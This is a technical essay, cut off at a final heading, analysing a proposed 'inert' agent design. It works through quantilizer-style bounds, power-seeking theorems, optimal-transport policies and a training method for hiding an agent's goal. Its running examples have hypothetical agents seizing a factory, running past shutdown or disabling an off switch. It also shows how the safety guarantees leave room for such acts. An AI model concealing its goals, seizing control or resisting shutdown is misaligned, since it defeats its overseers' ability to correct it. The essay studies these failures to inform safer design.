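In the formal version, the designer has a proxy for what they want and trusts that the proxy's average error is below c for actions drawn from the distribution. If the agent samples only from the best fraction f, the expected overestimate is at most c/f, because in the worst case all of the error lies in that fraction. An average error of 0.001 could become 0.1 in the best 1% of actions. Demski and Garrabrant leave open where such distributions come from and how to estimate c. Hobson's designer has to estimate Q(B)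 instead, and has no better way to do it.

Sampling gives a partial answer. If inspectors draw n actions from Q and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that Q(B), the probability of a harmful action, is below about 3/n. Bounding it below one in a million takes about three million inspections. That might be feasible for errands. It is harder for programs or persuasive messages, because inspectors would need to recognise the harmful ones, and the most worrying ones look harmless.

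The designer has a stronger tool for actions already known to be harmful, which is to set Q(a) to 0. This rules out action a under every utility function with positive prior probability, because an average of probabilities can be zero only if each of them is zero. It works however much noise P contains, but only for actions that somebody has thought of.

### How a uniform choice can favour power

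*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that treating all actions alike is a modest choice for a designer who doesn't know which ones are dangerous. One of its examples is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Whatever the goal, a player who chooses uniformly at random goes down with probability 1/5 and takes one of the other four actions with probability 4/5, simply because there are more of them.

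The implications for safety depend on what the agent chooses between. Suppose going down is the only way to survive the opening of the game. Choosing at random among the five actions then kills the player four times out of five. But Turner and Tadepalli also consider a procedure that picks a random screen from those the player could see after 1,000 steps, then takes whatever actions lead to it. Far more of these screens are outside the first room than inside it, so the procedure nearly always leaves the room, which requires keeping the player alive. They compare the first procedure to turning a steering wheel at random and the second to driving to a random destination.

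Hobson's scripts are partway between single actions and final outcomes. This makes his robot useful, but it also makes the size of each set of options matter for safety. Suppose the operators plan to switch the robot off at noon and 180 of its 200 errands finish after noon. A uniform Q then gives a 90% probability to errands the robot can complete only by running past its planned shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli accept a trade-off of this kind, writing that being easy to redirect among actions seems less concerning than being easy to redirect among final outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

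If P is uniform as well, the condition may do nothing. When the agent chooses directly among outcomes whose utilities are drawn independently from the same range, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. An ordinary maximiser therefore already has a uniform average policy and meets the condition, and no other policy would do better under any of the utility functions. Without knowing the utility function, we can't predict which outcome this agent will choose, but if 90% of the outcomes require it to stay on, we can be 90% sure that it will.

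### Whether a scheme based on expected utility can escape

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of options to another if, whenever its goal leads it to favour the first set, some relabelling of that goal leads it to favour the second. Their general result is that if n different relabellings always do this, and never produce the same goal twice, then at least n times as many versions of the goal favour the second set as the first.

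They illustrate this with Pac-Man, who can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a utility maximiser dies. Swapping death's value with that of the cherry or the apple makes it survive. Of the six ways to assign these values, two favour death and four favour survival. The count is the same for an agent that minimises utility, and for one that chooses better options with exponentially greater probability. An agent that picks at random among options worth at least 3 favours survival in two cases and is evenly split in the other four.

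Their broadest theorem covers any procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options. They conclude that, for most reward functions, any such procedure will tend to keep Pac-Man alive at first. This result does not necessarily extend to every scheme based on expected utility, such as Hobson's agent, which maximises expected utility subject to a constraint.

The theorem requires the larger set of options to contain n relabelled copies of the smaller one, and the relabelling must leave the full list of options unchanged. "Most" here means most of the relabelled versions of each utility function. The decision procedure must also depend only on each option's expected utility and which set it is in. Hobson's agent violates this last requirement because Q assigns a probability to each action by name.

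Pac-Man illustrates the difference if dying stands for accepting shutdown. Suppose the six utility functions are equally likely, and Q gives shutdown a probability of 0.98 and the cherry and the apple 0.01 each. The policy below has the highest average expected utility of any that meets the condition. Turner and Tadepalli do not consider this policy.

| Utility of shutdown, cherry, apple | Ordinary maximiser's choice | Inert agent's chance of shutdown |
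|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Shutdown | 1 |
| 10, 0, 5 | Shutdown | 1 |
| 5, 10, 0 | Cherry | 1 |
| 5, 0, 10 | Apple | 1 |
| 0, 10, 5 | Cherry | 0.94 |
| 0, 5, 10 | Apple | 0.94 |

The agent uses its little freedom where shutdown would lose it the most utility, taking its favourite fruit 6% of the time in the last two cases. The average chance of shutdown is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.94)/6, or 0.98. All six utility functions now make shutdown more likely than survival, whereas the theorem would have at least twice as many make survival more likely as make shutdown more likely.

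The utilities of shutdown and the cherry are swapped between the first row and the third. A procedure that depended only on expected utilities would have to switch its choice from shutdown to the cherry, since the three numbers are the same and only their labels have changed. The inert agent accepts shutdown in both cases, so the broad claim is false. The theorem itself is still correct, and Turner and Tadepalli list decision-making that isn't retargetable among the cases where their results don't apply.

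The escape also works with more than three outcomes. If Q(B) is 2%, at most 4% of the prior can fall on utility functions under which the agent is more likely than not to take an action in B, since otherwise the average probability of an action in B would exceed 2%. A designer can therefore override the tendency for almost all of P, however many more options B contains than the alternatives.

That 4% could still include every real goal, if the rest of the prior is noise. The designer of the Pac-Man agent could put 0.98 on shutdown only because it was obvious which option was shutdown. For an agent that chooses among computer programs, someone would have to sort the programs that gain power from those that don't before the agent ran any, and anyone who could do that might well not need the agent's help to choose a safe program.

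## Computing the policy, exactly and by training

For a given P and Q, many policies meet the fixed-average condition, and Hobson's second step is to pick the one with the highest expected utility. But under this condition, more seizing under one utility function means less under another, so somebody has to decide how to weigh the utility functions against each other. A small invented example shows the problem.

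An agent works in a factory, and its goal is to make paperclips, staples, stamps or string, each with prior probability 1/4. It can make any of the four products or seize the factory. Seizing it would serve every goal, though to different degrees.

| Goal | Seize the factory | Make its own product | Make another product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Staples | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Stamps | 6 | 1 | 0 |
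| String | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser always seizes the factory and gets an average utility of 7. The designer sets Q to 0.04 for seizing the factory and 0.24 for each product.

Suppose the agent optimized only for the goal it actually has. With the paperclip goal, it could seize the factory 16% of the time if it would never do so under the other three goals, because 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04, the average chance Q permits. But it could reason the same way under each of the other goals. The average chance of a seizure would then be 16%, four times what Q permits.

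The natural compromise is to maximise the average over P. Let v(a, u) be the expected utility of action a for an agent with utility function u, given the present observation o. The problem is then to choose f so as to maximise

Σ_u P(u) Σ_a f(a | o, u) v(a, u)

subject to Σ_u P(u) f(a | o, u) = Q(a) for every action a.

As Hobson points out, the agent can solve this for one observation at a time, because the condition doesn't link different observations. A robot that could be in any of a million rooms only has to solve the problem for the room it is in.

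### Shipping probability from goals to actions

The joint probability of goal u and action a is x(u, a) = P(u) f(a | o, u). These unknowns form a grid whose rows add up to P and whose columns add up to Q, and the agent's problem is to find the grid with the highest total value. This is the optimal transport problem. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (Galichon and Henry, 2026) traces it to Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to move piles of dirt to build structures at the least cost. Leonid Kantorovich later gave it a probabilistic form, and shared the 1975 Nobel Prize in economics.

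The textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) explains Kantorovich's version with an operator who ships raw material from warehouses to plants. Each warehouse holds a known amount, each plant needs a known amount, and each route has a cost per unit. In Hobson's problem, the warehouses are goals, each holding P(u) units of probability, and the plants are actions, each needing Q(a) units. Shipping a unit from u to a costs −v(a, u), so the cheapest shipping plan is the best policy. At least one plan always exists, since the agent can sample its action from Q whatever its goal.

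The best plan for the factory gives the following policy.

| Goal | Seize | Make paperclips | Make staples | Make stamps | Make string | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 16% | 84% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.44 |
| Staples | 0 | 4% | 96% | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Stamps | 0 | 4% | 0 | 96% | 0 | 0.96 |
| String | 0 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Average | 4% | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% | 1.33 |

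The agent seizes only when it has the paperclip goal, because seizing increases utility most under that goal. It then seizes with probability 16%, the most that the condition allows for a goal with prior probability 1/4. The average utility is 1.33, compared with 7 without the constraint and 0.52 if the agent ignored its goal and sampled from Q.

The paperclip column has 4% entries because the condition is an equality, even though a staple maximiser has no use for paperclips. When the agent's goal is paperclips, it spends some of its paperclip-making time on seizures, so it has to make up the missing paperclips under the other goals. Also, no agent may make staples more than 24% of the time on average, but the staple goal comes up 25% of the time, so a staple maximiser sometimes has to do something else.

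### A price for each action

This problem belongs to linear programming, a branch of mathematics in which every solution can also be described by prices. Here each action gets a price p(a), measured in utility, and the agent takes an action only if that action has the highest utility minus price for its goal. The prices only change how the agent ranks its options, and nobody pays them. In the factory, the price is 9 for seizing, 0 for making paperclips and 1 for making any other product.

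| Goal | Seize, net of 9 | Make paperclips, net of 0 | Make its own product, net of its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Staples | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stamps | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| String | −5 | 0 | 0 |

For the paperclip goal, the last two columns describe the same action. For every goal, making a product that is neither paperclips nor the agent's own has a value of −1, so the agent never does it.

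One way to find the penalties is to start them all at zero and raise the penalty on any action that the agent takes more often, averaged over goals, than Q allows. At first the agent seizes the factory under every goal. As the penalty for seizing rises, it stops doing so under the string goal at 3, the stamp goal at 5 and the staple goal at 7. At 9, a paperclip maximiser is indifferent between seizing the factory and making paperclips, so any mixture of the two is optimal for it. The other three kinds of agent now always make their own products, which is slightly more than Q allows, so the penalties on those products rise too. When these reach 1, each of the three is indifferent between making its own product and making paperclips, and the averages can match Q.

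The prices also give a proof that no better policy exists. For any goal, an action's utility is at most its price plus the highest net value available to that goal, which is 1 for paperclips and 0 for the others. These highest net values average 0.25. The condition fixes how often the agent takes each action, so the prices average 0.04 × 9 + 0.72 × 1 = 1.08 under any policy that meets it. Such a policy can therefore average at most 1.33, which the policy in the table achieves.

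A designer can use the prices to calculate how much average utility is lost by making the agent safer. Moving one percentage point of Q from seizing to making paperclips would lower average utility by 0.01 × (9 − 0) = 0.09. If that loss seems small for the added safety, Q(seize) is probably too high.

Prices alone don't determine the 16%, though, because they make a paperclip maximiser indifferent between two actions. The agent still has to pick the mixture that gives the required average. With a continuous prior, such ties almost never happen. Galichon and Henry describe this case, in which one distribution is continuous and the other has finitely many points. The prices divide the continuous space into cells, one for each point, and the best prices give each cell the same probability as its point. Here, a cell is the set of utility functions for which a given action is best net of its price.

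Suppose an agent can either allow a shutdown or prevent it, and the gain from preventing it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 across possible utility functions. If Q(prevent) is 1%, the penalty for preventing the shutdown is 9.9. An agent that would gain more than 9.9 always prevents it, and any other agent always allows it. No agent randomizes, so the condition offers no protection for the 1% of utility functions with gains above 9.9.

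A similar result holds for a long but finite list of goals. With n goals and m actions, some optimal plan uses at most n + m − 1 goal–action pairs, according to *Computational Optimal Transport*. Since each goal needs at least one action, at most m − 1 goals can have more than one. An agent with 10,000 possible goals and 200 possible errands, following such a plan, would therefore randomise under at most 199 goals.

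### How much computation it takes

The errand-running agent's problem has two million unknowns, which modern solvers can handle. Hobson's "infinite compute" is needed to calculate the inputs. The solver needs v(a, u) for every pair of action a and utility function u, so the agent has to forecast the outcome of each action and score it under every u. If the actions are raw motor commands, there are roughly 10^95 of them, too many for the agent even to write down the table of values.

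Galichon and Henry list several kinds of solver. The auction algorithm is the easiest to follow and is close to the story about rising prices. For the factory, we can divide the probability into 100 equal parts, which gives each goal 25 bidders, with 4 places for seizing and 24 for making each product. A bidder without a place picks the one with the highest utility minus price. It then raises the price of that place by the gap between its best and second-best options, plus a small amount ε. Any bidder already holding that place loses it and has to bid again.

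The auction ends when every bidder has a place. *Computational Optimal Transport* proves that the total is then within nε of the best possible, where n is the number of bidders. The utilities in the factory are whole numbers, so with 100 bidders any ε below 0.01 guarantees the exact optimum, a total of 133.

A faster and now more popular approach adds a reward for randomness, equal to ε times the entropy of the grid. The agent then takes each action with probability proportional to

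exp([v(a, u) − p(a)] / ε)

so it usually prefers actions with a higher net value without insisting on the very best one. A procedure called the Sinkhorn algorithm finds the prices by adjusting the rows to match P, then the columns to match Q, and repeating.

As the smoothing parameter ε shrinks to zero, the policy approaches the exact solution. As ε grows, it approaches the coin-tossing agent, which samples from Q regardless of its goal. Every agent in between also meets the fixed-average condition. In the factory with ε = 1, a paperclip maximiser seizes about 13.6% of the time, a staple maximiser about 2.1%, and the average utility is about 0.84.

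Because the row and column totals are fixed, rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalising the mutual information between goal and action. A designer can therefore make an inert agent's actions reveal less about its goal by increasing ε, but the agent then achieves less utility. The average policy equals Q for every value of ε.

### Doubling the staples

The 16% chance of a seizure depends on the arbitrary scale the designer chose for the utilities. Suppose the designer doubles every number in the staple row, so that seizing is worth 16 to a staple maximiser and making staples is worth 2. A staple maximiser would still rank its options in the same order and accept the same gambles.

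The best policy nevertheless changes completely. A staple maximiser now seizes the factory 16% of the time and a paperclip maximiser never does. The average score is 0.04 × 16 + 0.21 × 2 + 0.72 × 1 = 1.78, compared with 1.57 if the paperclip maximiser had continued to do the seizing. The penalty for seizing rises to 14. Doubling the staple utilities is more than enough to cause this change, because any multiplier above 10/7 (about 1.43) moves all the seizing to the staple maximiser.

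Adding a constant to a row doesn't change which policy is optimal. The total probability in each row is fixed, so the constant changes every policy's score by the same amount.

A commenter on Hobson's post made this objection in general terms. The functions u and 2u represent the same preferences, so the policy should be the same for both, but it depends on which one the designer writes down. The commenter suggested normalising the utilities, but noted that the policy would then depend on the method of normalisation.

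The factory shows how much it can depend on that. The original table follows one reasonable rule, that making one's own product is worth 1. Another reasonable rule is that each goal's best action is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. Under this second rule, seizing is worth 1 for every goal, so the designer gains nothing by moving it from one goal to another. The best policy is then for the agent to seize the factory 4% of the time under each goal and make its own product the permitted 96%.

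This second rule is sensitive to irrelevant options. Suppose the designer adds an action that destroys all the world's paperclips and gives it zero probability in Q, so the agent can never take it. A paperclip maximiser rates this action at −90, and the others rate it at 0. The paperclip utilities now range over 100 points instead of 10, so the rule shrinks them to a tenth of their former size relative to the others, and the paperclip maximiser's chance of seizing the factory falls from 4% to 0.

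The commenter's second suggestion was "Solve bargaining, then make g bargain to choose f", where g is the prior and f the policy. This would treat the possible goals as parties to a negotiation and adopt the policy they would agree on. John Nash's solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains, where a party's gain is its utility under the agreement minus its utility if the talks fail. Doubling one party's utilities doubles the product for every possible agreement, so it doesn't change which agreement is picked.

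Neither the post nor the comment works out such a bargain. For the factory, suppose the agent samples from Q if bargaining fails. Under the Nash solution, a paperclip maximiser then seizes the factory 7.4% of the time, a staple maximiser 5.1%, a stamp maximiser 3.4% and a string maximiser never.

| How the designer weighs the goals | Paperclips | Staples | Stamps | String |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own product worth 1 | 16% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
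| The same, with staple utilities doubled | 0 | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| Best action worth 1, worst worth 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Nash bargaining | 7.4% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 0 |

Bargaining removes the dependence on scale, but the designer still has to choose the outcome if bargaining fails. If failure gives every utility function a value of zero, the first three figures in the last row become 8.0%, 4.8% and 3.1%. This change is small, but it might not be in other cases. The designer also has to choose between Nash's solution and its alternatives, and decide which utility functions to include, since including everything in P would include all the noise.

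The average is still 4% in every row because the condition requires it, so an observer who believes P has no reason to care which method the designer used. But the method matters to the factory's owner, because the owner's agent has one particular goal, and its chance of seizing the factory could be anywhere from 0 to 16%.

The owner might benefit from this problem if the designer multiplies the installed goal's utilities by a small number, because the seizures then go to other goals. With the paperclip utilities at a tenth of their original size, a paperclip maximiser never seizes the factory and still makes paperclips 96% of the time, since no other goal competes for that action. This works only if P contains other goals that are served by the same harmful action and would take up the whole allowance. A designer could just as easily make the opposite mistake of writing the installed goal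 in large numbers, perhaps because it seems important, which gives that goal priority for every dangerous action.

### Training an agent to hide its goal

An exact solver needs a complete list of goals and actions. Agents that learn by trial and error don't have one, so a designer would have to approximate the condition through training. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, by DJ Strouse and colleagues, describes the closest established method, which rewards an agent for revealing its goal when β is positive and penalises it for doing so when β is negative.

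Strouse and colleagues call the average policy the base policy and the agent Alice. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws a goal and gives it to Alice. At every step, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her action probabilities under that goal and the base policy, multiplies it by β, and adds the result to her reward.

The algorithm then updates Alice with REINFORCE, a standard learning rule that makes an action more likely if the rewards that followed it were higher than expected. A second term in the update moves her action probabilities in the current state directly towards the base policy or away from it. Alice learns to hide or reveal her goal now, and to head for places where she can do so later.

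Strouse and colleagues also describe a version for observers who can't see Alice's actions, just as an observer usually can't see the torques in a robot's joints. It uses the information that her position gives about her goal. This version is harder to train because the algorithm has to keep count of how often she visits each state under each goal.

They tested the method in two small games in which Alice knows the goal and a second agent, Bob, has to infer it by watching her. They trained Alice alone, then froze her policy and trained Bob.

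The first game takes place on a 5 × 5 grid. One of the two upper corners is worth +1 and the other −1, and only Alice knows which is which. With β = 0.025, she moves left or right at once, so her first step usually reveals the goal. With β = −0.025, she goes up as far as she can before turning, which hides the goal for as long as possible without lengthening her route. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice was hiding it than when she was sharing it.

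Alice loses nothing by hiding her goal on the grid, but in the second game hiding it requires a longer path. She needs a key to open one of two doors. A key that fits only the right door is close by but reveals her goal, and a master key that fits both is farther away. Without any penalty, she always took the shortest path, and Bob reached the door before her or at the same time in nearly every episode. With β = −0.25, she learned to fetch the master key from about half of her starting positions, and Bob then beat or tied her much less than half the time.

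These experiments are small, with two goals, a few actions and a policy stored as a table. For the grid, Strouse and colleagues trained five Alices of each type and reported only the best of the ten Bobs they trained for each Alice. But the experiments show that a learning algorithm can keep track of the base policy during training and use it to change the agent's behaviour, which an inert agent would also require.

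### A penalty for inertness

A penalty on disclosure does not make the factory agent inert. An ordinary maximiser seizes the factory under every goal, so seizing it does not disclose which goal the agent has. The maximiser therefore gets the highest available reward and incurs no penalty, however heavily disclosure is penalised.

Rewarding disclosure works better. If the reward is large enough, the agent has to act differently under each goal, so it can seize the factory under only one of them. It always seizes the factory when its goal is paperclips, and otherwise makes the product its goal calls for. The average chance of a seizure falls from 100% to 25%, but the designer cannot choose this figure because it is the prior probability of the paperclip goal.

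For inertness, the penalty has to depend on the distance between the base policy and Q. A natural training objective, which does not come from Hobson or Strouse, is

average reward − λ KL(base policy ‖ Q)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with natural logarithms, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective recovers the prices from the transport problem. Differentiating the penalty shows that it adds λ ln[base(a) / Q(a)] to the agent's utility for action a, whatever its goal, apart from a constant that is the same for every action. This makes actions the agent takes too often on average less attractive relative to those it takes too seldom. Training adjusts the prices, so the designer doesn't have to calculate them in advance.

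A finite λ enforces the condition only approximately. In the factory, the best policies under this objective are as follows.

| λ | Average chance of a seizure | Paperclip maximiser's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7% | 35% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 4.03% | 16.1% |

Even a penalty of ten times the utility of making paperclips for each unit of divergence allows more than twice as many seizures as Q does. The excess depends on how λ compares with what the harmful action is worth to the agent, which the designer may not know beforehand.

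A simpler penalty would keep the agent close to Q under each goal separately. The average of these separate divergences equals the mutual information plus KL(base policy ‖ Q), so this penalty encourages hiding and inertness together. In the factory example, it would never produce an inert agent whose actions depend on its goal. Seizing is the best action under all four goals, so any agent this penalty produces that favors its goal at all will seize the factory more than 4% of the time on average. The transport solution avoids this by having the agent seize less often than Q prescribes under three goals so that it can seize more often under the fourth.

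A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no agent trained with a penalty on the distance between its base policy and a fixed Q. Recent work on goals and information has other purposes. For example, *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) studies the mutual information between actions and goals because it affects how efficiently an agent learns. A more distant goal gives less information about which action the agent took, since different routes can end in the same place.

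*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) covers agents that plan around what an observer will infer, including agents that hide their goals. According to the paper's discussion of possible scenarios, an agent whose only objective is to hide its goals may do nothing. If its only objective were instead to match Q, it would do nothing only as often as Q prescribes.

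*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) measures how much a sequence of states reveals about a human's goal. The paper uses this quantity to study how much power people keep when they work with an AI system, and doesn't train anything to hide a goal. One of its results also applies to Hobson's agent. If goals and outcomes are scrambled so that each goal reliably produces the wrong outcome, the mutual information stays the same although nobody gets what they want. Rewarding an agent for disclosure therefore isn't enough to make it useful, so the objective still needs the average reward.

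Anyone who tried the inertness penalty would have trouble estimating the base policy. Strouse and colleagues had only two goals, so they could add up the probabilities exactly. With a large P, the algorithm would have to sample goals, and the best policy tends to concentrate a harmful action in the few goals that gain most from it. If 0.1% of goals account for all the seizures, a batch of 100 sampled goals has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. The penalty would then be absent in most batches and very large in the rest.

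Training also weakens the requirement that the condition hold for every observation. The algorithm measures the penalty only in the states the agent visits, so the penalty hardly constrains behaviour in rare ones. For example, a factory agent might get its one good chance at a seizure during a power cut, but never have experienced one in training. An exact solver would compute the right policy when the power cut came, which a trained agent can't do.

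## Checking the claim that random utilities give safe random outputs

If an agent met the fixed-average condition for every observation, even during a power cut, we would still need an argument that it is safe. Hobson briefly argues in *Instrumental ignoring AI, Dumb but not useless* that if the designers picked a utility function at random, they would get "a safely random output", so people only have to do better than random when they choose one.

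The argument has three steps. First, if the designers draw the utility function from P, the agent's action follows the distribution Q. Second, the designers have chosen a Q that hardly ever produces a harmful action. Third, designers who choose a utility function carefully will do no worse than if they drew one at random.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on how clever the agent is or require anyone to foresee or recognise dangerous outputs. Suppose a certain 100-character message would give its sender control of a bank's computers, and the agent has worked out the message from what it observes. An ordinary maximiser with a use for money would send it. If Q is uniform over 100-character messages, an inert agent with a randomly drawn goal would send it with probability about 10^−198, the same as if it hadn't worked out the message.

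### Drawing the goal at random

The first step is correct, since the fixed-average condition also holds for the harmful set B as a whole. Let f(B | o, u) be the total probability that the agent takes an action in B when it observes o and has utility function u. If the designers draw u from P, the probability of harm is

Σ_u P(u) f(B | o, u) = Q(B)

The result is exact, so the agent is neither more nor less dangerous than Q, however the policy divides the harm among the goals.

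The proof assumes that the goal is independent of the observation. Suppose the goals are paperclips and staples, each with prior probability 1/2, and Q gives seizing power a probability of 1%. At a depot full of wire, the agent could seize power 2% of the time if its goal is paperclips and never if its goal is staples. If a company sends only its paperclip machines to wire depots, they will seize power there 2% of the time, although the policy meets the condition at every depot.

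The second step, that Q is safe, depends on how well the designers can inspect Q, and programs and persuasive messages are hard to inspect. Even if Q is safe to sample from, the third step has a problem because designers don't draw goals at random.

### One chosen goal

The condition still gives some protection to designers who install a particular utility function u. The sum that equals Q(B) contains the term P(u) f(B | o, u), and none of its other terms is negative. This term is therefore at most Q(B), and dividing by P(u) gives

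f(B | o, u) ≤ Q(B) / P(u)

No better general bound exists, because if P(u) is at least Q(B), the agent can reach this one by doing all of its harm under u. The factory agent did this when it made seizures only under the paperclip goal.

The bound soon becomes useless as the number of possible goals grows. With 1,000 equally likely goals and a Q(B) of 0.04, the bound is 0.04/0.001 = 40, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The agent could take an action in B with certainty under forty of the goals and never under the other 960, and Q(B) would still be 0.04. With 1,000 goals, the bound restricts the agent only when Q(B) is below 0.001.

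With a continuous prior, any single utility function has probability zero, so there is no guarantee for it. The agent could take a harmful action with certainty under that function without changing the average. It could even do so under every utility function that can be written down, because finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, and everything on such a list has a total probability of zero. Maximising average expected utility wouldn't prevent this, because these functions contribute nothing to the average. Complexity weighting avoids the problem by giving each describable function a positive, though possibly tiny, probability.

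Even if the utilities are rounded so that each of 100 outcomes gets one of eight values, there are 8^100, or 2^300, possible utility functions. A uniform prior gives each of them a probability of 2^−300, so Q(B) has to be below 2^−300 for the designers to get any protection.

### Designers who leave some of the choice to chance

Designers could also choose at random, but from some distribution H other than P. H can equally describe an outsider's uncertainty about which goal a certain company will install. Let r be the largest value of H(u)/P(u) over all utility functions. The probability of harm is then

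Σ_u H(u) f(B | o, u) = Σ_u [H(u)/P(u)] P(u) f(B | o, u) ≤ r Q(B)

because replacing every ratio with the largest one can only increase the sum. If H equals P, then r is 1, and the bound is the same Q(B) as for a random draw. If H puts all of its probability on one function u, then r is 1/P(u), which gives the bound for a single chosen goal. If H allows a goal that P excludes, r is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

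This version suggests that designers could keep more of the protection by setting only the scores they care about. If they care about only five of the 100 outcomes, they could set those five scores and draw the other 95 from P. The largest ratio is then 8^5, or 2^15, instead of 2^300. If Q(B) is 2^−40, the chance of harm is at most 2^−25, or about one in 34 million, whereas setting all 100 scores would give no useful bound. The designers would have to accept an agent with arbitrary preferences about the other 95 outcomes, and they would have to actually sample those scores from P rather than make up numbers.

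The same result follows from the data processing inequality, a general theorem in information theory. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) reviews a family of divergences, which measure how far one distribution departs from another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the member of order 1, and the member of order infinity is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions. All of them obey the inequality, so passing two distributions through the same random process cannot increase the divergence between them.

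Here the random process is the agent, which turns goals into actions. Goals drawn from P produce actions with distribution Q. Goals drawn from H produce another distribution over actions, whose divergence from Q is at most that of H from P. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) also expresses the divergence of order infinity as the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. Drawing goals from H instead of P therefore cannot make any harmful set of actions more than r times as likely. The theorem covers continuous priors too, with densities in place of probabilities.

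### Bits in and bits out

The bits of selection for a utility function are log2(1/P(u)), so picking one of 1,024 equally likely goals takes 10 bits. If s is the number of bits, the bound for a chosen goal becomes

f(B | o, u) ≤ 2^s Q(B)

Each extra bit of selection doubles the bound. Selecting a goal with a prior probability of about one in a million takes 20 bits. With that much selection, a harmful set with probability 2^−100 under Q has a probability of at most 2^−80, which is still less than one in 10^24.

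| How the designers choose the goal | Bits of selection | Bound if Q(B) is 2^−100 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw it from P | 0 | 2^−100 |
| Pick one of 1,024 equally likely goals | 10 | 2^−90 |
| Set 5 of 100 scores and draw the rest | 15 | 2^−85 |
| Pick a goal with prior probability 2^−20 | 20 | 2^−80 |
| Pick a goal with prior probability 2^−50 | 50 | 2^−50 |
| Set all 100 scores | 300 | None |

A probability like 2^−100 is realistic only when actions are long strings and Q is spread over nearly all of them. For the errand-running robot, Q gives each of 200 commands a probability of 1/200, or about 2^−7.6. If one of those commands is harmful, eight bits of selection are enough to remove the guarantee.

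In a comment below his post, Hobson wrote that the agent produces at most as many bits of optimization as the bits of selection put into its utility function. He doesn't define bits of optimization, but an older definition from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) fits. Take the probability that a random selection would do at least as well as the process did. The optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that probability's reciprocal. For example, getting the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes takes 2 bits, because a random pick does at least as well a quarter of the time.

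Hobson's remark follows from the bound for a single goal when Q is the random selection. Suppose an agent with utility function u always takes an action from T, the set of its best actions. Then f(T | o, u) is 1, and the bound, which applies to any set and not just harmful ones, gives 1 ≤ Q(T)/P(u). So Q(T) is at least P(u), and log2(1/Q(T)) is at most log2(1/P(u)). If the agent's owners put in 20 bits, it can't reliably choose actions from a set whose probability under Q is less than about one in a million.

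The word "reliably" is needed because an agent can also be lucky. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 LessWrong post, averages optimization power over all possible outcomes when the result is uncertain. On that measure, Hobson's remark is slightly wrong. If there are very many distinct actions, an agent that samples from Q and ignores its goal scores about 1.44 bits on average with no selection at all, because some of its samples happen to be very good. An inert agent's average score can exceed its bits of selection by up to the same 1.44 bits, which hardly matters next to 20 bits. Neither post makes this calculation.

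A more serious mistake would be to average the bits of selection. Suppose the designers draw the goal from P 80% of the time and install a pet goal with prior probability 2^−100 the other 20%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of their choices from P is about 19.3 bits, which looks safe against a harmful set with Q(B) = 2^−100. But the pet goal could be the one that leads the agent to cause harm, and then the chance of harm is 20%. Using the largest ratio, which corresponds to about 97.7 bits, avoids this mistake.

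Bits also don't measure how hard or how dangerous an action is. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two adjacent buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, though both take the same effort. The commenter also complained that working out the default distribution is nearly the whole problem. In Hobson's design, the designer chooses this distribution, Q, and the agent needs very few bits to do something terrible if Q already makes that fairly likely.

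### An off switch and a thousand goals

A machine whose only decision is whether to disable its off switch shows what these bounds mean for an individual owner. Suppose that staying on would serve all 1,000 equally likely goals, though to different degrees. This assumption follows the familiar argument that *Why Instrumental Goals are not a big AI Safety Problem* sets out and then disputes.

An ordinary maximiser disables the switch under every goal. If Q gives disabling it a probability of 0.04, the inert agent with the highest average utility disables it under the forty goals where doing so adds the most utility, and leaves it alone under the other 960. A visitor who believes P but doesn't know the goal can only say there is a 4% chance that the agent disables the switch. If the goal is one of the forty, the agent disables the switch every time, and the owner, who knows the goal, can predict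 this.

That machine behaves exactly like an ordinary maximiser with the same goal. No test of the machine by itself could show that its design is inert, because inertness depends on how the agent would behave across all 1,000 goals, and the owner's machine has only one of them.

Installing a goal at random is still much safer with this design than with an ordinary maximiser. Because the average chance of disabling the switch is 4%, at most 40 of the 1,000 goals can make the agent certain to disable it, and at most 80 can make it do so at least half the time. Under at least 600 goals, the agent leaves the switch alone more than 90% of the time.

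An owner who wants protection whatever the goal could ask for it directly, by requiring that f(B | o, u) be at most some cap for every u. The solver can handle this extra constraint easily. With a cap of 0.08, at least 500 goals have to share the harm. With a cap of 0.04, every goal must have exactly the average probability, so the goal no longer has any influence on whether the agent disables its switch. But in that case the cap protects the owner, and the fixed-average condition contributes nothing further. (Quantilizers have a bound of this kind for each agent separately.)

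### Why good intentions don't count

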